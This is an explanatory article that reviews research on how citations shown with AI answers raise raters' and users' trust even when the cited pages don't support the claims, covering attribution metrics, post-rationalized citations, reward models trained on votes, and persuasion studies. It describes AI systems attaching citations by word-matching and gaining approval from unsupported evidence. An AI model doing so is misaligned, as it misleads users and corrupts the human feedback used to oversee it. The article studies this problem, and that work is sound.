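# How citations and displayed evidence raise approval of unsupported answers

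## What it means for a source to support an answer

Displayed evidence is anything an AI system shows as grounds for its answer, such as references, links to web pages, quotations, excerpts, or figures. It became common as people began using language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) for search. For example, a generative search engine searches the web and writes an answer with numbered citations, whereas an ordinary search engine returns a list of links. The citations are meant to let readers check the answer.

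People also judge answers by their citations, whether or not they check them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Search Arena* that raters (the paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users who score or compare answers) tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. Developers train models on judgments of this kind, so a weakness in how people rate answers can affect the answers models give. How much this matters depends on what a citation should do, and a citation can fail to do it in several ways.

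### How a reference can fail

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, give the example of a three-sentence answer about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. The first sentence describes the telescope's purpose and has no citation. The second credits Webb with the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system and with a picture of the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region, and has two citations. The third is about Webb's planned study of the next object to arrive from interstellar space and has one citation.

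All three references lead to real pages on NASA's and CNN's sites. But the NASA page cited for the planet claim is about researchers using Webb to confirm that a planet exists, which is not the same as photographing one. The CNN page is about the Pillars of Creation, not the planet. Only the reference in the answer's last sentence supports everything in its sentence. A reader who looks only at the answer sees three bracketed numbers and cannot tell which reference fully supports its sentence.

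A reference for the claim about the planet could go wrong in other ways too. A fabricated reference would name an article that nobody wrote, probably with a plausible title and authors. A broken one would point to an address where no page loads; the page may once have existed, so the reader can't tell whether it ever supported the claim. An irrelevant one would lead to a real page, such as one about the telescope's launch, that neither supports nor contradicts the claim. A misquotation would put "first direct image" in quotation marks where the page has "first confirmed planet". A quotation out of context would copy the page's words exactly but omit the phrase "contrary to early press reports" that came before them. The page might also contradict the claim, for instance by dating the first such image to years before Webb's launch.

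Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider invented references relatively easy to spot and associate them mainly with models that have no search component, such as early versions of ChatGPT. They are easy to spot at least for readers who try to open them. A working page on the right subject takes more work to check, because the reader has to compare it with the sentence that cites it.

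### The test for support

Liu and colleagues make that comparison using a rule from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Under this rule, a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree, with some chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to P, s".

Their running example is a conversation about George Harrison. A user asks about his first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers that he was 25. A judge can't check "he was 25 years old" on its own because it doesn't identify the man or the occasion, so the judge first uses the conversation to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old at the release of *Wonderwall Music*." The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of the album's release (November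 1968). The paragraph doesn't state his age, but it still supports the answer because a reader can calculate it from the two dates.

A source can support a statement that uses different words, as long as the statement doesn't go beyond the source or distort it. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to reject an entire output if any part of it was unsupported, or if it had misleading wording, missing context or small changes of detail. An altered or truncated quotation can fail this standard even though the page is real and on topic.

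Some cases remain hard to judge. Suppose a source gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions. Annotators can reasonably disagree about how much outside knowledge to allow, which is one reason Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example and used the majority judgment.

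### Truth, support and use

The test does not cover whether the source is right, because Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to other measures. It also does not cover whether the model drew on the source when it produced the answer. Wallat and colleagues add that condition. They call a citation faithful only if the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. This causal influence can be called "use" for short.

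A statement can be true even if the cited document doesn't support it and the model didn't use that document to produce it. Wallat and colleagues imagine a system that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife. The system produced the answer from its training and cited the document because it contains the word "Berlin".

A source can support an answer even when the answer is false and the model didn't use the source to produce it. Suppose a travel site lists Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model that learned the same mistake in training answers "Sydney", and a separate search step then attaches the travel site as a reference. The page supports the answer because it makes the same claim, even though the capital is Canberra and the page played no part in producing the answer.

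Finally, a model can use a source and still write an answer that is false and that the source does not support. Suppose a model retrieves a page that describes Sydney as Australia's largest city, and then writes that Sydney is the capital. If the model would have written something else without the page in its input, then the page caused the error, even though the page does not contain it.

Of the three properties, use is the hardest to observe. An answer drawn from a document can be identical, citations included, to one that came from training and was matched to a document afterward. Wallat and colleagues call this later matching post-rationalization. If a system writes the answer first and then looks for sources, the sources cannot have shaped it. For systems that retrieve sources before writing, finding out whether the answer used them requires an experiment.

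Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They had it answer real user questions with five documents available. From its answers they took short cited phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one to the end of a different document, without any factual context. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document. With a randomly chosen document, the model cited the planted phrase in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The share rose to 55% with documents the model had earlier cited for something else, and to 57% with documents it had marked as relevant but never cited.

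This is decent evidence that the model often attaches citations by matching words, and weaker evidence about how often citations in general are unfaithful. The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but that figure is how often one model cited a document after a stray phrase was added to it, in the condition with the highest rate. The experiment also assumes that adding the phrase leaves the rest of the model's processing unchanged, and Wallat and colleagues note that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

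In the opinion piece *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) want citations that back up the answer so that people can verify it, even if the cited source was not the reason for the output. That seems right for a reader who only wants to know whether to believe the claim. It is wrong for a reader who takes the citation as an account of where the answer came from, for example to find out whether a medical system relied on the guideline it cites. Raters are mostly in the first position. They can check support by opening the source and can sometimes check truth elsewhere, but they have practically no way to check whether the system used the source.

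### Scoring a whole answer

Support is a property of one statement and its sources. To score an entire answer, Liu and colleagues count in two directions:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{statements that need a source}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations in the answer}}$$

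On this view, nearly every statement needs a source, even an obvious one such as that the Pope is Catholic, because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Exceptions include a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

Take an answer with 5 statements and 6 citations. The citations fully support 3 of the statements, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. Of the 6 citations, 4 support the statement they belong to, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a score called F1, the harmonic mean:

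$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.60}{0.67 + 0.60} \approx 0.63$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't score well by doing well on only one. A system that attached a hundred pages to every sentence could get high recall but very low precision. One that cited only one sentence in ten, always correctly, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, for an F1 of only 0.18.

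Partial support needs a rule of its own. If a sentence credits cycling with better heart health and lower cholesterol, and one page covers the heart while another covers cholesterol, each page supports half of the sentence and the two together support all of it. Both citations then count towards precision. They don't count if some claim in the sentence remains uncovered, or if another citation already supports the whole sentence alone. By these rules the telescope answer scores one third on recall and one third on precision: the CNN page earns nothing, because neither reference in its sentence covers the image of the planet. (Across the four commercial engines that Liu and colleagues audited in early 2023, recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%.)

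Citations that merely confirm the wording of the question can raise a precision score even when the one fact the user asked for has no source. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how long the character Gabby was in a coma in a novel. The system answered "three months", but it attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" (the book's title) and none to the three months.

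### How votes train a model

Recall and precision take careful reading, and much of the feedback that shapes language models is quicker to collect. A preference vote is a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes how developers turn such votes into a trained model. In outline:

1. Raters compare pairs of answers. Each vote leaves a record with the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one.
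2. Developers take a language model and modify it to output a single number, a score, for any answer. They adjust it until it tends to score the preferred answer in each pair above the rejected one. The result is a reward model.
3. The model that will talk to users, the answering model, writes answers to a further set of questions, and the reward model scores them.
4. A training algorithm changes the answering model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point keeps it from chasing the score at any price.

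The link between votes and scores in the second step is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A wins the vote is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a rater chooses answer A depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives it 73%. During training, the reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%, so training pushes the scores towards agreement with the raters' choices.

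OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model from before ChatGPT, using about 33,000 questions for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. By 2026, leading models go through many more rounds of training, and a good part of it rewards verifiably correct answers in areas like mathematics. Votes are still used where answers can't be checked this way. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ends with a stage that combines rewards based on votes with rewards for verifiably correct answers.

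None of these steps requires a rater to open a source. A recorded vote shows which answer won but not why. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

### Reading a coefficient

Researchers also use the Bradley-Terry formula to study what raters respond to. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) fitted the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The fitted formula included a strength for each model and extra terms for features of the answers, such as length. Each extra term has a Bradley-Terry coefficient, which estimates how much a difference in that feature shifts the odds of winning.

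LMSYS divides the difference between two answers' values by their sum, then normalises the result. Applied to citation counts, 6 against 4 gives (6 − 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.2 before normalising, and so does 60 against 40.

Miroyan and colleagues follow this approach and report a coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations. Since $e^{0.209} \approx 1.23$, an answer that is one standardised unit (not one citation) ahead on citations has its odds of winning multiplied by about 1.23. If the contest was otherwise even, this raises the answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. If the answer was already going to win 80% of the time, its chance rises to about 83%.

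A coefficient of this kind also can't show whether citations themselves raise approval. Answers with more citations may be better researched, and raters may be responding to the research. LMSYS gives the same warning about length, which may correlate with quality, and names randomised trials as the way to establish cause.

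## Experiments that change the references and keep the answer

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. If researchers vary only the references and randomly assign people to versions, better research behind the answers can't explain a difference in ratings. Two experiments from March and April 2024 did this, and both found that people trusted answers more when they came with references. It is harder to tell how much the quality of the references mattered. A third experiment, from August 2024, recorded both whether people accepted right and wrong answers and how they rated them, and the two measures gave different results.

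### Zero, one or five links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a website where people could ask any question. They recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant was to ask ten questions, which ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences, and rate their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. They also randomly assigned those who saw citations to get either "valid" or random ones.

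For the "valid" citations, the system wrote the answer first, ran a Google search on the answer's text, and attached the top result or the top five. This method, called post-rationalization, included no check that the pages supported the answer. The random citations were search results from earlier participants' questions, so someone who asked how far away the moon is might have got a page about mortgages. The experiment therefore compares links to real pages that were probably on topic with links to real pages that were probably off topic.

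Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher with either one or five citations than with none, but the 0.07 gap between one and five was not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues suggest that extra citations have diminishing returns and that a single well-chosen one may be enough to reassure people. Another possible reason is that each participant saw the same number of citations throughout, so nobody could compare a five-citation answer with a one-citation answer. Voters in *Search Arena* see two answers side by side, which may be why the number of citations matters there.

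The 0.4-point gain from citations is modest. Ratings within each group had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of more than 2 points, so the gain is about a sixth of a standard deviation. In the same data, answers to factual questions scored higher than answers to other questions by a similar amount, 0.37 points.

### Whether random links raised trust

In the abstract of the version published at AAAI, an AI conference, Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust and that this "held true even when the citations were random". The paper doesn't test that claim directly. In the main text, they compare answers without citations only with answers whose random citations the participant had checked by moving the mouse over the number to see the web address. The checked answers averaged 7.55 and the answers without citations averaged 7.73. The difference was not significant (p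 = 0.38, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 38% of the time).

This comparison leaves out most of the random citations. It also isn't randomised, because participants chose which citations to check, and they may have checked the answers they already doubted.

The supplement comes closer to a test. It reports a regression, a statistical model that estimates the separate contribution of several factors to a rating. Having citations added 0.394 points, and having random ones subtracted 0.268. Taken at face value, random citations therefore beat no citations by

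$$0.394 - 0.268 = 0.126$$

Ding and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, but the group sizes and the spread of the ratings allow a rough one. Treating all ratings as independent gives a standard error (how much an estimate would vary if the study were repeated) of about 0.11. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, then runs from about −0.1 to +0.3. The regression therefore neither establishes nor rules out that random citations raised trust.

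The supplement's figures also aren't quite consistent. About 44% of the participants who saw citations saw random ones, so the regression implies an average gain from citations of 0.394 − 0.44 × 0.268, or about 0.28, while the simple averages give 0.41. Adjustments for demographics or different coding of the random condition could explain the gap, but it still makes the 0.126 estimate shaky.

Citations appeared on the screen as bare numbers, such as [1], and participants saw the web address only when they moved the mouse over the number. They did this for about a tenth of the answers that had citations. In the rest, valid and random citations looked the same to them.

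That makes the penalty for random citations puzzling. If only the checked answers lost trust, their ratings would have had to fall by about 2.7 points each to lower the overall average by 0.27. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Discovering a random link could also have made people suspicious of later answers, but Ding and colleagues tested for this and found no significant change. Much of the penalty may reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups.

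The abstract's claim is probably right for people who don't check the citations, because random and valid citations were the same to them, and citations overall raised trust. The study has too few checked answers to conclude much about people who do check.

### One bad link among several

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used far more participants and controlled the answers more tightly. They collected Google's AI-written answers to nine queries in January 2024 and showed them to 4,927 US adults, also recruited through Prolific. Five queries were policy questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change.

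Li and Aral randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. One group (814 people) saw the answers with all references removed, and another (785 people) saw the same text with clickable references. The remaining groups saw other changes, such as coloured highlighting of uncertain statements. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, using a 7-point scale for each quality. Li and Aral then reversed the bias scale and averaged the five ratings into one trust score.

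References raised the trust score by 0.091 points, with a standard error of 0.020. They also raised people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points on another 7-point scale. The gain in trust is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is smaller than the gain Ding and colleagues found, even after allowing for the different scales. References significantly raised trust in the answers on AI and jobs, civilian oversight of police, and inflation, but not in the other six.

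The inflation answer mistakenly recommended policies for fighting *deflation*, such as cutting taxes. It cited a real article about how governments fight deflation, which matched part of the answer but addressed the opposite problem. References still raised trust in this answer.

To test bad references, Li and Aral altered one link in the answer to each of seven queries. They replaced a reference with a broken link in five answers and with a working link to an irrelevant page in the other two. They left out the inflation and vaccine queries because the original answers to both were already inaccurate. Each person in the reference group rated three answers with an altered link and four without one, in random order.

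Because everyone rated both kinds, the analysis could compare people with themselves:

$$Y_{iq} = \beta \times \text{Altered}_{iq} + \lambda_i + \eta_q + \epsilon_{iq}$$

Here $Y_{iq}$ is person $i$'s trust in the answer to query $q$, and $\text{Altered}_{iq}$ is 1 if that answer had an altered link and 0 if not. The term $\lambda_i$ accounts for how trusting the person is in general, $\eta_q$ accounts for how believable that query's answer is to everyone, and $\epsilon_{iq}$ is the error term. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of the altered link on trust.

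The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.021, with a standard error of 0.014, which is not significant. The 95% interval is

$$-0.021 \pm 1.96 \times 0.014 \approx -0.05 \text{ to } +0.01$$

Having references produced a gain of 0.091, and altering one link removed an estimated quarter of that. At the lower end of the interval, it removed about half. So an answer with one bad link kept much of the benefit of having references, and possibly all of it.

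An insensitive measure seems unlikely to explain this null result, since the same kind of within-person comparison found a drop of 0.213 when participants saw that few other users, rather than most, had found an answer helpful. A bad link is also harder to notice than a low approval figure, because a broken link looks like a working one until somebody opens it.

The result is much weaker for irrelevant pages than for broken links:

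| Type of altered link | Queries | Change in trust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 5 | −0.021 | −0.05 to +0.01 |
| Irrelevant | 2 | −0.009 | −0.14 to +0.12 |

The estimate for irrelevant pages comes from only two queries, so it is compatible with losing all of the 0.091 gain or none of it.

Li and Aral summarise their result by saying that references raise trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated". That is fair if it means that one bad link among unaltered ones did little visible harm to trust. No participant was assigned to see an answer whose references were all invented, so the result doesn't cover such answers. The 0.091 figure also pools answers with and without altered links, so it isn't a clean estimate of what valid references add.

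*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) repeats the stronger reading in its review of earlier work, stating that users tend to trust output with references "even when those sources are fabricated or irrelevant". Ding and colleagues tested irrelevant references, and Li and Aral tested single bad links, but neither experiment tested a fully fabricated list.

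### Many ratings from the same person

Both experiments collected several ratings from each participant. Some people give high ratings to everything, and if such a person is assigned to the group with references, all nine of their ratings will be high. Those nine ratings therefore provide less evidence than nine ratings from nine different people. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by person, which means calculating them to allow for this dependence.

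Li and Aral clustered their standard errors in their test of altered links, but not in the main model that produced the 0.091 estimate, so its standard error of 0.020 is probably too small. Ding and colleagues' analysis has the same weakness, because they ran a plain regression on 3,040 ratings from about 300 people.

Li and Aral answer this objection well with a separate check called randomization inference. They kept the ratings as they were, shuffled the group assignments at random 500 times, and recalculated the effect each time. If references made no difference, the real result should look like a typical result from the shuffles. Only 3% of the shuffles gave an effect as large as the real one (p = 0.030).

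The paper describes the significance of this result as unchanged, which is true in that p is still below 0.05, but p was below 0.001 in the main model. Another of the paper's findings, that people trust AI answers less than the same text labelled as ordinary search results, was no longer significant in the check (p = 0.272).

A p-value of 0.030 for an effect of 0.091 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.042, roughly twice the published one. With that standard error, the 95% interval for the gain from references runs from about 0.01 to 0.17. References probably did raise trust, but the size of the gain is uncertain, and so is the share of it that a bad link removes.

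The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what clustering would do to the results of Ding and colleagues. When each person gives $m$ ratings and any two ratings from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

A doubled standard error with nine ratings per person implies a $\rho$ of about 0.4. If the correlation was similar among the people who asked their own questions, ten ratings per person would multiply the standard error by about 2.1. The 0.394 gain from citations would then have a standard error of about 0.19 and be borderline significant. The 0.268 penalty for random citations would no longer be significant, which fits with how few people could have noticed that the citations were random. The correlation may well have been different in that study, so this is only an indication. Still, the evidence that references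 raise trust depends more on the agreement between two separate experiments than on the very small p-values in either of them.

### Trust and reliance

Trust in these two experiments is a rating, whereas reliance is what a person does with an answer, such as adopting it as their own. Higher trust can be harmless if the answers are right, and people can say an answer looks well supported and still reject it. To find out whether references mislead people, a study has to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately.

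In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 US adults answer difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictional AI system called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Each participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources, one per question.

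The researchers counted a participant as relying on Theta if the participant's final answer matched Theta's. Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence in their final answer and whether Theta's response offered a good justification.

| Theta's answer | Shown with it | Participants who agreed | Confidence in own answer | Rating of justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Nothing | 67.2% | 4.55 | 2.58 |
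| Right | Sources | 73.4% | 5.50 | 4.45 |
| Right | Explanation | 78.2% | 5.26 | 5.52 |
| Right | Both | 79.9% | 5.83 | 5.99 |
| Wrong | Nothing | 78.2% | 4.92 | 2.81 |
| Wrong | Sources | 68.2% | 5.43 | 3.90 |
| Wrong | Explanation | 82.8% | 5.47 | 5.51 |
| Wrong | Both | 76.9% | 5.61 | 5.44 |

(Agreement with bare wrong answers was high because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

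When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources lowered participants' agreement with it by 10 percentage points but raised their rating of its justification by more than a point. Developers who collected only the ratings, as they do when they train a model on approval, would have seen the sources as an improvement to the wrong answer.

The higher confidence is harder to interpret because participants rated their confidence in their own final answer. Some who saw a wrong answer with sources had used the sources to find the right one, so they had good reason to feel confident.

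When the answer already had an explanation, as most chatbot answers do, however, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 6 points and barely changed the rating of the justification (5.51 without sources and 5.44 with them). For right answers, the rating still rose by about half a point. Sources seem to add less approval when the text already gives reasons for the answer. This may partly explain why Li and Aral, whose answers were two or three short paragraphs, found such a small gain.

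Explanations misled participants more than sources did. They raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, except when the explanation contradicted itself. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contained this kind of contradiction. Participants agreed with those 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong explanations that were consistent.

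Whether sources help overall depends on how often the system is right. With half of Theta's answers wrong, participants reached the correct answer about 45% of the time with nothing added, 53% with sources alone, and 52% with sources and an explanation. If the system were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would reach the correct answer about 69% of the time with sources alone (0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8) and about 74% with sources and an explanation. Encouraging agreement does less harm when the system is more accurate. However, people may behave differently once they know the system is usually right.

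### Why the results differ

The reassuring result from Kim and colleagues depends on the quality of the sources. All of them were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, so they could expose Theta's mistakes. In free-form comments, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it conflicted with its sources. The sources helped even though most participants never opened one. Readers can't use a broken link or an unrelated page to correct an answer, and Kim and colleagues warn that such links might do harm by making the answer look more trustworthy.

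The experiments also differed in what participants could compare. In the experiment with Theta, each participant saw some answers with sources and some without, so a missing source stood out. One participant called the lack of links "a red flag", and 29 said they had rejected Theta's answer because it had no sources. In the other two experiments, participants saw references either with every answer or with none. Those who saw none had no reminder that answers could include references.

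None of the three experiments tests the most worrying case, a wrong answer whose references are all fabricated or irrelevant. Ding and colleagues didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and Aral varied one link at a time and left their two known faulty answers out of that test. Kim and colleagues paired wrong answers with good sources. People who don't open the references would plausibly trust a wrong answer with bad references about as much as a properly sourced one, since the two can look the same. Trust ratings don't measure whether they would also act on it.

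### Evidence from 2026

All three experiments used systems and participants from 2024, and people have since had much more practice with AI search. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which satisfaction stayed high, even for systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen. That fits the earlier results but is weaker evidence about cause, because the chatbots differed in much more than their references. Users may have liked a system with less accurate references for its writing or speed.

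Interviews in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggest that users now want many sources but also distrust them. Some participants said "the more sources the better", and one theme was a wish for at least ten good ones, whereas a single citation was enough in 2024. Several also doubted that AI systems can provide genuine sources, because they had followed links to websites that were fake or didn't exist. People with that experience may trust a row of links less than participants did in 2024, although interviews can't measure how much less.

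## Why evidence persuades people who have not read it

Most participants in the 2024 experiments never looked at the sources behind the answers they rated, yet references raised their trust, so the content of the sources can't have persuaded them. Four explanations seem plausible, and more than one may be true. They lead to different predictions about whether extra citations raise trust further, whether experts are immune, and how trust changes after someone checks the sources.

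### Four explanations

One explanation is that people who aren't thinking hard take the presence of citations as a reason to accept an answer. Psychologists distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on surface features such as who is speaking. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed students a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by either sports celebrities or average citizens. The quality of the arguments had more influence on students who had a reason to care about the product, while the endorser had more influence on those who didn't.

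The number of arguments can also be a cue. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which some people seemed to be relying on a simple rule, roughly that a longer case is a better one. These people agreed more with messages containing nine arguments than with messages containing three. Wood and colleagues add that argument quality should matter little to people who use this rule, because noticing a weak argument often takes careful reading. A rater who counts citations without opening the cited pages would be doing something similar.

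Research on strong and weak arguments is only a partial guide to good and bad citations. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken object that Petty and Cacioppo didn't separate two ways an argument can be strong. It can describe a result the reader wants, or it can make that result seem more probable, which is mainly what a citation does.

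Another explanation is that people find it reassuring to be able to check. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. They argue that citations, by letting readers monitor an AI system, raise trust even in readers who never check.

Baier's idea explains why people who trust a system don't check it, but not why being able to check it would make them trust it. People may infer that anyone who offers to be checked has nothing to hide, as they might with a mechanic who invites customers into the workshop. That inference is sound only if enough customers go in and look to make bad work risky for the mechanic.

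Citations may also suggest that other people endorse the claim. Ding and colleagues connect this to social proof, the tendency to follow what others appear to do or approve. In Li and Aral's experiment, telling people that few rather than most users had found an answer helpful changed their trust more than twice as much as references did, which suggests that explicit approval from others can strongly affect trust. A citation is a less direct endorsement because whoever wrote the cited page has usually never seen the answer, and if the page is irrelevant, it doesn't endorse the claim either.

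Citations used to be a sign of research, because a person who wrote a properly referenced answer normally had to find the sources and read at least some of each. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative because it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it indicates. A language model can add a reference in a fraction of a second, whether or not any research took place. Readers who learned from textbooks and journal articles that references are a sign of work may still assume this when it is no longer true.

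### Photographs that make claims seem true

Psychologists have studied similar effects with other additions that look like evidence but provide none. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed students the names of celebrities and gave them about three seconds to judge a claim about each. Half the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive", and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". Half of the names came with a photograph of the person at work, which didn't show whether the person was still alive.

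Photographs made students more likely to answer "true" both when the claim was that a named person was alive and when it was that the person was dead. If the photographs had simply suggested life, they would have lowered agreement with "dead". The experiment was run in two versions, with 92 students in New Zealand and 48 in Canada. In both, the effect was clear for unfamiliar names but not statistically significant for familiar ones.

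In another experiment, with 54 students, short verbal descriptions worked about as well as photographs. The description of John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, gave his sex, ethnicity and hair, and included the words "political leader" and "podium". The last experiment showed 70 students trivia statements such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", sometimes with a picture of macadamia nuts. The pictures raised belief in difficult statements but had no significant effect on easy ones.

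Newman and colleagues suggest that the additions help people produce "pseudoevidence", meaning thoughts and images that seem to fit the claim. The title of a cited page or the name of a website might do the same. But Ding and colleagues' participants saw bare numbers like [1], which give the reader nothing to imagine, so pseudoevidence can't fully explain why citations raise trust.

*Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (2015), by the same group, reports several replications of the photograph effect but finds that it depends on the setting in which people judge the claims. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues found no increase in "true" answers when they added photographs to a study of how misleading information distorts memory.

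### Irrelevant neuroscience and a meaningless equation

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested the effect of adding neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation said that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. A bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants saw these explanations with an added claim that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits. This claim explained nothing further.

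Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students taking a neuroscience class. Among 48 experts, it did not raise ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered ratings of good ones.

This effect has held up fairly well. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting data. The 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations mainly among people with less expertise.

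Based on the published coefficients, adding irrelevant neuroscience about doubles the odds of a higher rating from someone whose highest qualification is a high school diploma, as does replacing a restatement with a real explanation. For people with a degree in natural sciences, the neuroscience has almost no effect, and for postdoctoral researchers and professors in the field, it cuts the odds by about 40%. These estimates assume that the effect changes steadily from one level of expertise to the next.

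Neuroscience has not raised ratings in every test. Väth and colleagues also gave a single item to 887 biology and biochemistry students over many years of lectures. On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated the good explanation lower with neuroscience (0.28) than without it (0.83). In the online study, ratings differed about as much between items as between good and bad explanations, so a result from one item may not hold for others.

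A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found that adding neuroscience to material had a mild but highly significant effect on how favorably people rated it. The effect was stronger when people could compare versions with and without the neuroscience, and when they rated how satisfying the material was rather than how convincing. Both results matter for AI training, because raters who vote on preferences compare answers and often choose the one they find more satisfying.

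By contrast, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) found in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* that brain *images* have little persuasive power. An earlier experiment had suggested that a picture of a brain makes an article more credible. After failing to build on that result, the team repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, used mathematics instead. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. He added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and presented an equation "to describe sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects, and the symbols in the equation corresponded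 to nothing in them.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain was a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. Experience with research papers didn't protect people. The effect was no smaller among the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, than among people who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics probably did protect people, though Eriksson notes that people with science degrees may differ in other ways too. This is a single experiment with some small groups, so it is weaker evidence than the neuroscience research.

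### Graphs that failed to persuade

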